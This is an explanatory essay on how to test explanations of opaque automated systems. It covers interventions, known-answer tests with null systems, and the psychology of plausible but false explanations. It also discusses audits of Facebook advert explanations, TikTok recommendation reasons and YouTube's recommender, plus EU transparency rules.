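# Testing Explanations of Opaque Automated Systems: Interventions and Known-Answer Tests

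## Why a convincing explanation can be false, and two ways to test it

An automated system is opaque when the people who use it, study it or face its decisions cannot directly see why it produced a given output. Many systems that now sort information and screen people are opaque in this sense, yet explanations of them are plentiful, from companies, software tools and researchers. People tend to accept an explanation that sounds right, but sounding right is weak evidence that the explanation is true. Two kinds of test give better evidence. An investigator can change something and observe what follows, or can try the explanation, or the method that produced it, on a case where the correct answer is already known.

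A recommender is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a person, and in what order. A large platform may have millions of candidates, so the software usually works in stages. A quick pass cuts the candidates to a manageable number. A statistical model, trained on records of what people did before, then estimates how likely this person is to click on each one, watch it to the end or share it. A formula combines the estimates into a single score, and the feed shows the highest scoring items first. Any pattern such as "show cooking videos to people who like gardening" is encoded in a large set of learned numbers, not written down as a rule. The company usually keeps these numbers private and often retrains the model. The user gets a short explanation, such as "because you watched", or a help page listing the factors that count.

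A fraud detector gives each bank transfer, card payment or benefit claim a score for how closely it resembles past fraud. Developers typically train it on old cases that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest, using facts such as the amount, the country, the hour and the history of the account. The institution picks a threshold and either sends cases above it to a human analyst or blocks them automatically. A threshold low enough to catch most fraud also catches many honest customers, so the analyst wants to know why a case scored high. The answer is often a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to one output, such as +0.4 for the country and +0.1 for the amount.

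An explanation is a claim about what made a system produce an output or a pattern of outputs. The help page makes such a claim, and so does the row of scores on the analyst's screen. In 2020 the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished two qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what drives the system's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, so an explanation that names two of the three inputs behind a score is more faithful than one that names none.

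An explanation can be convincing or accurate without being both. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model, the kind of system that generates text, can answer wrongly and still give a faithful account of how it reached that answer. A persuasive account that leaves out what mattered is more troublesome. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers several findings of this sort about the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. The text can omit factors that influenced the answer. Researchers have also trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly, and human readers of such text failed to work out which steps had caused which.

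### One set of records, several stories

False explanations persist partly because many explanations can fit the same facts. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 transfers through a fraud detector. One hundred of them are foreign and made at night, and the detector flags 90 of these. The other 900 are domestic and made during the day, and it flags 9 of these. One analyst concludes that the detector reacts to foreign transfers, and another that it reacts to night transfers. Both explanations fit the data equally well because the foreign transfers in these records are exactly the ones made at night. More records of the same kind would give more precise estimates of the two flag rates, but they would not show which explanation is right.

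This problem is called underspecification, meaning that the observations fit several conflicting explanations of what drives the output. Two different detectors could also flag exactly the same transfers in this set, even if one relied on the country and the other on the hour. In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) note that different models can reach the same prediction by entirely different reasoning.

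An intervention can distinguish between the two explanations. It is a deliberate change to an input, an account's behaviour or an internal part, with the rest held fixed, made to see what follows. Here the bank can copy the 100 foreign night transfers, change only the hour to noon, and run the copies through the detector. The detector will still flag about 90 if it reacts to foreign transfers, but only about 1 if it reacts to night transfers.

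That settles the disagreement between the two analysts, but neither had considered that the detector might need both conditions before it flags a transfer, or that either one might be enough. Changing the country to a domestic one while keeping the hour at night also distinguishes these two possibilities.

| What the detector reacts to | Flags per 100 after moving the hour to noon | Flags per 100 after making the country domestic |
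|---|---|---|
| Foreign transfers | about 90 | about 1 |
| Night transfers | about 1 | about 90 |
| Only the two together | about 1 | about 1 |
| Either one alone | about 90 | about 90 |

A real detector may fall in between, at 50 flags for instance, which would mean that the hour matters but other factors do too.

Testing one input while holding the rest fixed is difficult. Suppose the detector also receives the number of hours since the customer last logged in, and that number tends to be large at night. An analyst who edits the clock time but not the login field may see no change and wrongly conclude that the hour plays no role. When another input carries the same information, the output may not change, which Dembinsky and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of tests that remove or alter inputs. Altered inputs can also be unlike anything in the system's training data. A foreign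 transfer at noon is ordinary, but a photograph with a grey square over the middle is not, and a model's response to it may be poor evidence of how the model treats normal photographs. Access also limits which interventions are possible. A bank can edit the inputs to its own detector, but a researcher outside a platform can usually change only what an account does and then watch the feed.

### Why people accept false explanations

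The analyst who favoured the foreign-transfer explanation probably did so because it matched what analysts expect fraud to look like. Psychologists have studied this habit of favouring explanations that fit expectations for decades, mostly without machines. Their experiments show that feeling you understand something is weak evidence that you do, and they show where that feeling comes from.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their design. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, work. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.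 Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

It is less clear exactly what the drop in the ratings measures. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so the exercise may lower people's confidence in general as well as showing them a particular gap. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how radio waves carry the sound. A regular user of a video feed could easily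 make the same mistake, because they know which videos they get more of after clicking on others and may take that for knowledge of how the feed ranks videos.

People also overrate explanations that come from others. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants. Some explanations were circular, such as saying that crushing candy can produce visible light because the candy is crushed. Adding jargon, such as a phrase about colliding charged leptons, raised satisfaction with circular explanations by an average of 0.68 rating points but did not make them easier to comprehend. Adding jargon to complete explanations did not raise satisfaction. Made-up terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", also raised satisfaction with circular explanations, so participants cannot have learned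 anything from the words themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. When participants had to produce their own explanation, their satisfaction with the version containing jargon fell by 0.42 points.

The best-known evidence concerns people's explanations of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions that some of the pairs were meant to influence. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant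 to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, seeing the relevant pair doubled the share who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of the students could recall nearly all of the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their responses by consulting a theory about what would cause such a response, rather than by observing the cause through introspection. They discuss two older experiments that support this. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, and helped those who were stuck by setting one cord swinging. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied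 that the swinging cord had played any role. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders were present, yet insisted that the others had made no difference. People who only heard the experiments described made the same mistake about how participants would behave, as one would expect if both groups relied on a shared theory.

This evidence is limited because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. They also accept that people sometimes report correctly, when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. That dispute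 matters less for judging explanations of machines than for the philosophy of mind, because on either reading people gave fluent and sincere reasons, and differences in quality could not explain their choice among four identical pairs.

### The case against plausibility as a standard

Even so, researchers have often graded their explanation tools on plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence) cites an earlier review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common criterion. Researchers usually ask people to mark the parts of a picture or text that justify the right answer, then compute how much those parts overlap with the ones the tool highlights.

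The paper objects that this calculation compares a person's marks with the tool's marks and leaves out the model's decision process. A high score is reasonable evidence that the tool agrees with people, but people and machines may decide differently, so the score doesn't show whether the tool has described the machine. The consequences are worst when the model is wrong. Every model makes some errors, and a tool tuned to produce plausible explanations will produce them for the errors too. The paper calls these misleading explanations and argues that choosing tools for their plausibility makes them more common. Users then can't use the explanations to tell good decisions from bad ones, which was a large part of the reason for wanting them.

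If a fraud analyst's screen shows that a transfer scored high because the account number ends in 7, the analyst can see that something has gone wrong and let the payment through. A tool that replaced this reason with "foreign country" would look better but remove the warning. Still, as Dembinsky and colleagues observe, the odd explanation may be an accurate account of a bad model or an inaccurate account of a good one, and the analyst can't tell which by studying the explanation more closely.

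Plausibility still has value. A complete list of a network's internal numbers would be faithful but useless, and *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* grants that plausible explanations help people understand a decision and trust it. The paper proposes making explanations look sensible when the model is right and strange when it is wrong. That seems the right use of plausibility, but the link between plausibility and correctness has to be shown for each tool, which requires a separate record of when the model was right.

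### What a known-answer test buys

A check on an explanation is worth little unless some result could have counted against the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this condition independence. Its example is a method that describes a language model's internal state in ordinary words. The method might say, for instance, that the model is deciding to soften bad news. That description is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful, so someone has to derive a prediction from it that might fail.

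A known-answer test tries an explanation, or a method of producing explanations, on a case where somebody fixed or recorded the correct answer beforehand. The four identical pairs of stockings were such a case for human explainers. For software, researchers can build a small model from a formula they wrote and check whether the method recovers the formula. They can also use a null system, which is known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights, and check whether the method reports the mechanism anyway. Studies of human users need a similar control, and some use placebo explanations, whose content is random or irrelevant.

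Null systems matter because how often a method reports absent mechanisms affects how far its reports can be trusted. Suppose researchers test 100 candidate mechanisms, of which 20 are real. Their method reports 90% of the real ones and 40% of the absent ones, which makes 18 true reports and 32 false ones. Only 36% of its reports are right. If it reported 5% of the absent mechanisms instead, it would make only 4 false reports, and about 82% of its reports would be right.

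In general, if r is the share of candidates that are real, h the share of real ones that the method reports and f the share of absent ones that it reports, the chance that a report is right is

r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

The formula implies that effort should go toward f rather than h. Raising h from 90% to 100%, with f still at 40%, would lift the chance only from 36% to 38%. Yet a typical demonstration of a new method presents real mechanisms that the method found, which is evidence only about h. Estimating f requires testing the method on cases where there is nothing to find.

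The test also requires a fair number of null systems. If a method makes no false reports on 20 of them, f could still be as high as 14%, since a method with that rate would pass by luck about one time in twenty. If f is 14%, the chance that a report is right is 62% rather than 82%. Lowering the limit on f to 5% would take about 60 null systems with no false reports.

Even then, nobody knows r for a deployed system, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 5% of the candidates are real and a method has h at 90% and f at 5%, slightly less than half of the candidates it accepts are real. Also, h and f are measured on systems simple enough for someone to know the answer, and a method may do worse on a large commercial model. A failed known-answer test is therefore easier to interpret than a passed one. If a method reports mechanisms in systems that have none, there is little reason to believe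 it elsewhere without further evidence.

### How researchers measure explanations

In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt called for this kind of testing in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that interpretability research, which tries to understand how neural networks work, relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. They wanted hypotheses that could fail, baselines showing what a method produces when there is nothing to find, measurements instead of hand-picked images, and trials with human users.

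Their paper illustrates this by rewriting one hypothesis several times. It starts with the claim that neurons which respond to a particular feature are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute. A better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding them would not show that they do anything. A still better version predicts that ablating those neurons, meaning removing or neutralising them, will make the network less accurate. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons were. The paper contrasts this with a rival account in which the network spreads the same information across many neurons.

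The difference between the weaker and stronger versions has mattered in practice. One team found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative in tone, and the discovery was influential. When other researchers removed the neuron, the network still detected tone almost as well. This result does not establish what the neuron did, because other neurons may carry the same information, just as the time since the last login could stand in for the hour of a transfer.

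The 2026 review by Dembinsky and colleagues covers the methods developed since. They went through 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a way of scoring explanations automatically, without human subjects. They sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The table lists some of the larger ones and two small ones that matter for testing.

| Measure | Publications proposing it | What a good score suggests |
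|---|---|---|
| Alter inputs in the order that the explanation ranks them | 75 | The explanation is faithful |
| Compare with reasons marked by people | 69 | The explanation is plausible |
| Measure the size of the explanation | 51 | The explanation is concise |
| Compare with the rule behind an artificial dataset | 50 | The explanation is faithful, if the model learned the rule |
| Compare with a model whose logic is readable | 12 | The explanation is faithful |
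| Randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes | 5 | The explanation depends on the model |

These are counts of proposals, so they do not show how often anyone uses each measure. Comparison with a recorded answer is the most common idea, with 119 publications, but in 69 of them the answer came from human judgement. Those studies test whether the explanation agrees with people, which is a weak standard because an explanation can seem plausible to people and still be false.

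The 50 publications with artificial datasets come closer to a known-answer test, but the researchers know the rule that generated the data, not necessarily the rule that the model learned from it. For example, if the label "fraud" depends only on the country, but foreign transfers happen to take place at night, a model might rely on the hour and be right every time. An explanation method that correctly named the hour would then score worse than one that named the country. Checks against a readable model avoid this problem because researchers can inspect the logic that the method is supposed to recover, but only 12 publications proposed them.

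The largest group in the table applies interventions. Typically, the researcher deletes the input that the explanation ranks highest, then the next, and so on, recording how fast the model's performance falls. A steep fall suggests that the explanation picked out inputs the model needed. If the ranking is right, deleting from the bottom should keep performance high for as long as possible. Redundant inputs and unnatural test cases can make these results misleading, just as they can mislead the bank. Some researchers retrain the model after each deletion to avoid the unnatural cases, but the retrained model may work differently from the original.

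Dembinsky and colleagues found that few of the measures offer any threshold for a good explanation, and that researchers have no settled way to combine several scores into one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model. Without thresholds, Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparing an explanation with a naive or random one. For example, a deletion score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without the score from the same test with the inputs ranked at random.

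## Facebook's and TikTok's stated reasons, checked against known facts

Most explanations that people read about opaque systems come from the companies that run them. Facebook attaches a "Why am I seeing this?" button to its adverts, and TikTok offers something similar for the videos in its main feed. Readers usually can't check these explanations. Someone told that an advertiser wanted people interested in electronic music doesn't know what the advertiser asked for, and few people could list every video they have ever liked. Researchers could check Facebook's explanations because they bought the adverts themselves and knew which audience they had requested. For TikTok, they ran the accounts that received the videos, so they knew everything those accounts had done.

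### Buying adverts on Facebook

Three processes determine who sees a Facebook advert. Facebook infers users' attributes, such as an interest in parenting, from their activity on and off the site. An advertiser picks attributes to define an audience, or uploads a list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers. Facebook then runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach the same person. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested how well the button's text explained the advertiser's choices. They did not test explanations of the auction because its result depends on every competing bid, and outsiders cannot see those bids.

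The team wrote a browser extension that recorded each advert and its explanation, and 35 of their colleagues and relatives installed it. It collected 26,173 adverts with explanations, but ordinary advertisers had placed them, so the team didn't know how they were targeted. To have adverts whose targeting they knew, the team ran 135 campaigns of their own, showing bland adverts for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice to the people who had the extension.

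It is hard to reach a few particular people through an advertising system, so the team typically bid €25 per thousand views, although Facebook suggested €7 or €8. Campaigns with an audience below 20 often failed, so in some campaigns the team mixed the volunteers into lists of strangers taken from public records. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the team gathered 254 explanations from 14 people.

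Most explanations had two parts. The first typically began "One reason you're seeing this ad" and gave an attribute the advertiser had supposedly chosen. The second began "There may be other reasons" and gave an age range, a gender and a place. Andreou and colleagues called an explanation complete if it listed every attribute that the advertiser had used and Facebook knew the user had, and correct if the advertiser had used every attribute listed. An explanation was incorrect if the first part listed an unused attribute, and misleading if unused attributes appeared only in the second part, where the word "may" qualified them.

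The table gives the main tests. Some campaigns served for more than one of them.

| What the team asked for | Campaigns | What the explanations contained |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes at once | 51 | One attribute |
| Three attributes at once | 28 | One attribute |
| Two attributes of the same type, one more common | 23 | The more common one, in all 52 explanations |
| People without a certain attribute | 3 | No mention of the exclusion |
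| An attribute bought from a data broker | 3 | The broker's name, without the attribute |
| No location | 65 | A location, every time |

None of the explanations for the 26,173 recorded adverts gave more than one attribute in the first part. This had already suggested that the explanations were incomplete, but each advertiser might have chosen only one attribute. The 79 campaigns with two or three attributes confirmed that the explanations were incomplete, because they still gave only one attribute even though every volunteer reached had all of them.

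Facebook's wording, "one reason", is partly defensible because it doesn't imply a full list, which could overwhelm a reader who is only curious. Its choice of which reason to show is more troubling, because it seemed to pick the most common attribute, which is usually the least informative. When the attributes were of different types, demographic ones took precedence over interests, and interests over behaviour. An advertiser who wanted to hide a sensitive interest could add a very popular one and expect Facebook to show that instead. Andreou and colleagues describe this selection rule only as likely, because they could run only a limited number of campaigns.

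In 65 campaigns the team specified no location, yet Facebook suggested in every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a particular place. The place was always the reader's current location, so the team suspected that Facebook filled it in automatically, and they did not think Facebook meant to mislead anyone. They classed the text as misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook had written only that there "may" be such a reason. But readers learn nothing about a particular advert from a sentence hedged to fit any advert, and most people who see their own town named will assume that the advertiser chose it.

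Fourteen people are a small and unrepresentative sample, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that Facebook's explanations list only attributes the advertiser used. The team found one in every campaign they designed for that purpose. The sample can't show how often the problem affected ordinary adverts. The team deliberately left out the location, which real advertisers may rarely do.

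Facebook passed one known-answer test in the same study. It also published a page listing the interests it had inferred about each user and the reason for each. The team created a new account, liked 22 pages about American politics and television shows, and did nothing else. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed each one to liking a related page, and the team found no sign of error. This was an easy test, because an account that has only liked pages can hardly have acquired an interest any other way, and because Facebook did not specify which page was responsible. About 97% of the 9,929 such explanations collected from the volunteers were similarly vague. A harder test would have mixed likes, clicks on adverts and installed apps, and checked whether Facebook attributed each interest to the right one.

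### Accounts that never commented on TikTok

TikTok announced its feature in December 2022. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) describes the feed as ranking videos by "a combination of factors" drawn from a person's activity. The Star (2022) listed the four kinds of reason users could expect to see: the person's interactions, such as watching, liking, commenting and searching; accounts the person followed or that TikTok suggested; recent posts from the region; and popular posts from the region.

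These are claims about the viewer's past, so checking them requires a viewer whose past is fully known. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used test accounts, whose whole history they knew because they ran the accounts themselves. Software operated the accounts and collected a large set of recommended videos, along with TikTok's explanations where it gave any. The researchers had some accounts like, share or follow, and others do none of these. They then compared each stated reason with what the account had done and with the data attached to the video.

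Many of the reasons did not fit the known facts. In the clearest case, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. This is a worse failure than Facebook's unrequested locations, because TikTok's wording has no "may" and so means that the account did comment. You can recognize the error without knowing TikTok's ranking formula, because a comment that was never posted cannot have caused a recommendation.

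For this one reason, the account works as a null system, and 34% is the rate of false reports. If accounts that do comment also saw the reason on 34% of their videos, it would carry no information about commenting. The figure is not the share of all TikTok's reasons that are false, because a person who comments constantly could see the same reason just as often, and for them it would at least describe something they had done.

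Other reasons were generic. Mousavi and colleagues found that some, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. These reasons may well have been true each time, but they can't explain why TikTok chose one popular video over others.

Because Facebook gives "one reason" and TikTok cites "a combination of factors," their explanations can omit factors and still be accurate, but they are inaccurate if they list a factor that did not exist.

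### What a matching reason leaves open

Checking a stated reason against an account's known history is a much better way to show that the reason is false than to show that it is true. Suppose a test account watches 50 cooking videos to the end and likes every one. TikTok then recommends another cooking video and gives the reason "You liked similar videos". The log confirms the likes, so the explanation passes the check. But the recommender may have responded only to the account watching the videos, much as the bank's detector could have reacted to the hour instead of the country.

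To find out, the researchers could run a second account that watches the same videos but likes none of them. If cooking videos then appear equally often in both feeds, the likes had little effect. Auditors do make such comparisons. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), for example, gave copied TikTok accounts different instructions.

This comparison shows whether liking changes how many cooking videos arrive, while the user's question and TikTok's explanation concern one particular video. To test that explanation directly, the missing likes would have to be the only possible reason for the second account not to receive the same video. That is far from practical. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts that behaved identically, and the hashtags on the videos in the two feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. With so much variation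 between identical accounts, a video's absence from one feed is almost no evidence about the effect of a like.

### Why findings about TikTok expire

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier audits of what personalises a TikTok feed. They created new accounts and ran them in pairs in January and February 2025. One account in each pair behaved neutrally, while the other watched certain videos for longer, liked some, followed some creators or connected from another country. Each account had four sessions of up to 250 videos, about a day apart.

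The earlier audits found that following a creator changed the feed most, but in 2025 watching had the strongest effect and following came second. Watching selected videos for four times their length had a clear effect, whereas the earlier work found little added effect from watching beyond 75% of a video's length. The overlap between identical accounts fell from 35% in the audit by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman to the 10% already mentioned.

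TikTok may have changed its recommender, but the study also offers other explanations. The available videos had changed, and livestreams and adverts now took up more of the feed. In some of the older set-ups, accounts had watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of other videos, which would have made watching appear to have less effect. The results also depended on the measure. By a strict count of shared hashtags, most feeds from other countries were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to one another. A looser count, based only on whether two videos had any hashtag in common, gave a similarity of about 65% between those feeds and American ones, and 80 to 90% among American feeds.

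The new ranking, which places watching above following, is fairly weak evidence. When one account of a pair watched some videos for longer, the similarity between the two feeds fell by only about 1% to 2% from the first 125 videos to the last 125. Most of the set-ups also ran only once.

After the experiment, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the records that TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for non-automated accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared normally. Following may therefore have seemed to have a weak effect because TikTok never registered it.

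This also affects audits of explanations, because a researcher's log records what the account clicked, which may differ from what the recommender received. If an account likes cooking videos on the website and TikTok never gives "You liked similar videos" as a reason, the explanation may still be accurate, because the recommender may not have received those likes. This objection does not apply to the finding about comments, because lost records could not create a comment that the account never made.

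Repeating an audit is also slow. The team spent about nine person-months on theirs. One earlier study's code was incomplete and the other's was unavailable, and TikTok changed its web page structure several times while they worked. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there.

Mosnar and colleagues borrowed a similarity measure from the audit of TikTok's explanations but did not test the explanations again. The 34% figure still shows that TikTok's reasons were not always correct when Mousavi and colleagues collected them, but it is poor evidence about what TikTok tells people now.

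### When the advertiser no longer chooses the audience

Facebook's explanations have also changed since 2018, partly because its advertising system has. Its parent company, now called Meta, removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. It also introduced tools that find an audience automatically from people's past purchases, browsing and responses to adverts, so advertisers who use them need not specify any interests. Buying adverts and comparing Facebook's explanations with the targeting the advertiser requested would now reveal less, because the advertiser may know little about why the system selected a particular person.

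In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) studied Meta's advert explanations and controls with 201 Facebook users, assigning each to one of two topics, parenting or body weight control. In three rounds about a week apart, participants shared the adverts they saw. In the second round, a randomly chosen group marked "See less" for their topic, which Meta says will reduce the number of adverts about it.

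The setting did not significantly reduce the number of adverts about parenting or body weight, and it worked less well for some people whose age and gender are associated with the topic. Random assignment makes this a fair test of the setting, but only 74 people used it (46 for parenting and 28 for body weight), so the study could have missed a modest reduction. Meta also warned on its help page that some adverts on the topic might still appear.

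Facebook's explanations gave these people little help. They did not show why adverts on an unwanted topic kept arriving, and they mentioned no local targeting for most adverts that were evidently local. In 2018, by contrast, Facebook had named places that the advertiser never requested.

The second result is harder to interpret than the first, because Castleman and Korolova did not place the adverts themselves and had to infer the targeting from the adverts' content. A local shop may have asked for a nationwide audience and left Meta's software to find people nearby. The explanation would then describe the advertiser's choice correctly but omit how the software narrowed the audience, which mattered more. Castleman and Korolova suggest that automated targeting caused both failures. This is plausible but untested, because the study did not compare automatically targeted adverts with ones whose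 audience the advertiser had specified.

### What European law requires platforms to disclose

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, contrasts two articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022. Article 27 requires online platforms to give a general account of how their recommenders work, including the main parameters and their relative importance. Article 26 requires them to give meaningful information about why a particular advert reached a particular person. A text like Facebook's therefore responds to a specific legal duty. TikTok's reasons for individual videos go beyond Article 27, which requires only the general account for ordinary videos.

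Platforms must publish the general account in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing the main parameters. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, which vary in quality. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audit reports. YouTube's auditors, from the accounting firm EY, wrote that they had changed the options offered to users and inspected the recommendations before and after. This intervention can show that an option has some effect, but not that the published list of parameters is accurate or correctly ranked. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms have different users and patterns of use.

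*Agentic AI* (2026) describes early audits in which outside researchers found significant gaps between platforms' documented ranking criteria and the behaviour they could observe. The documentation could be wrong, or outsiders may just not see enough to confirm it.

Access to the software might narrow the gap. The Act gives approved researchers a way to obtain data that platforms do not publish, which may include recommender code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much code would help by examining the recommender code that X released voluntarily. They followed the steps that the live system takes to build a feed and found 13 points where they could go no further because the release lacked a model, service, list of labels or configuration value that the code depended on. Where a model is missing, a reader can see that the code uses it, but not what it has learned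 to score highly.

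## Does YouTube's recommender push viewers to partisan videos?

The best-known explanation that outsiders have given of YouTube's recommender is that it radicalises people. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, the sociologist Tufekci (2018) described checking quotations in videos of Donald Trump's rallies and noticing that YouTube had begun to queue up white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Tufekci then opened another account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and let the recommender choose what followed. It was soon playing left-wing conspiracy theories. Videos about jogging led to ultramarathons, and vegetarianism led to veganism. YouTube earns more from advertising when people stay longer, and Tufekci suggested that more extreme videos keep them watching.

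The story that YouTube pushes viewers towards extremism had a motive and a mechanism, and many readers could recognise it from their own feeds. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, supported it, and the Wall Street Journal reached similar conclusions with his help. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) cites Caleb Cain's testimony that he was drawn into extremism through the site. Morris (2018) reported Tufekci's essay for Fortune and called the exercise unscientific, but the headline, *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, gave its conclusion as fact.

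The same observations also fit another explanation, that some people look for extreme videos because they want them, and the recommender offers them what similar viewers have watched. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know what these people would have watched if they had not followed the recommendations.

### Why viewing records and audits could not settle it

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing, and people's political tastes on YouTube resembled their tastes elsewhere on the web.

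A panel of this kind records what people clicked, but not what YouTube offered them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) filled part of this gap in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They used a browser extension that also saved the recommendations shown to 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. They counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and in 0.01% of video visits. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Chen and colleagues treat the 3% as a lower bound and add that YouTube may already have radicalised the most susceptible viewers before 2019.

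Even a complete record of recommendations and clicks doesn't show what these people would have watched without the recommendations. Suppose 30% of the videos someone watches are far-right. Without recommendations, the share might have been 10%, meaning they raised it, or 50%, meaning they lowered it.

In an audit, researchers have bots (automated test accounts) click on whatever YouTube recommends. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 bots. This method shows where the recommendations lead, but it doesn't compare the bots with viewers who saw the same videos up to that point and then ignored the recommendations. If a bot ends up among far-right videos, such a viewer might have watched even more of them.

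### One viewing history, four accounts

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) built a matched comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, starting from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and the team took 24,871 stretches of 120 consecutive videos from their records. About 66% of the stretches were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were mainly far-right. A random sample would have contained hardly any heavy far-right viewers, so the team chose 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones.

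For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three each chose their next 60 by a different fixed rule. One always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. Identical accounts still receive somewhat different recommendations, so the team repeated the procedure an average of 2.61 times per history.

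They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. The average score was zero, and higher scores were further right. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, was 0.08, and the team called a video far-right if it scored more than two standard deviations above zero, or 0.16. They then defined the viewer's preference as

preference = control bot's score − rule-following bot's score

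Suppose the control bot's 60 videos average 0.17, and those of the bot that takes the first sidebar video average 0.12. The preference is 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05, so the person chose videos further to the right than the recommender supplied. If the second bot had averaged 0.20 instead, the preference would be −0.03, which would support the radicalisation story.

| How the bot chose its videos | Estimated preference | In standard deviations |
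|---|---|---|
| First in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random from the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random from the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are positive, so on average the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched. The estimates are baselines rather than plain averages, because the regression also accounted for what each person had watched in the first 60 videos. The gap varied with this history and was small for centrist viewers. For the bot that took the first sidebar video, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so ten of them roughly doubled it.

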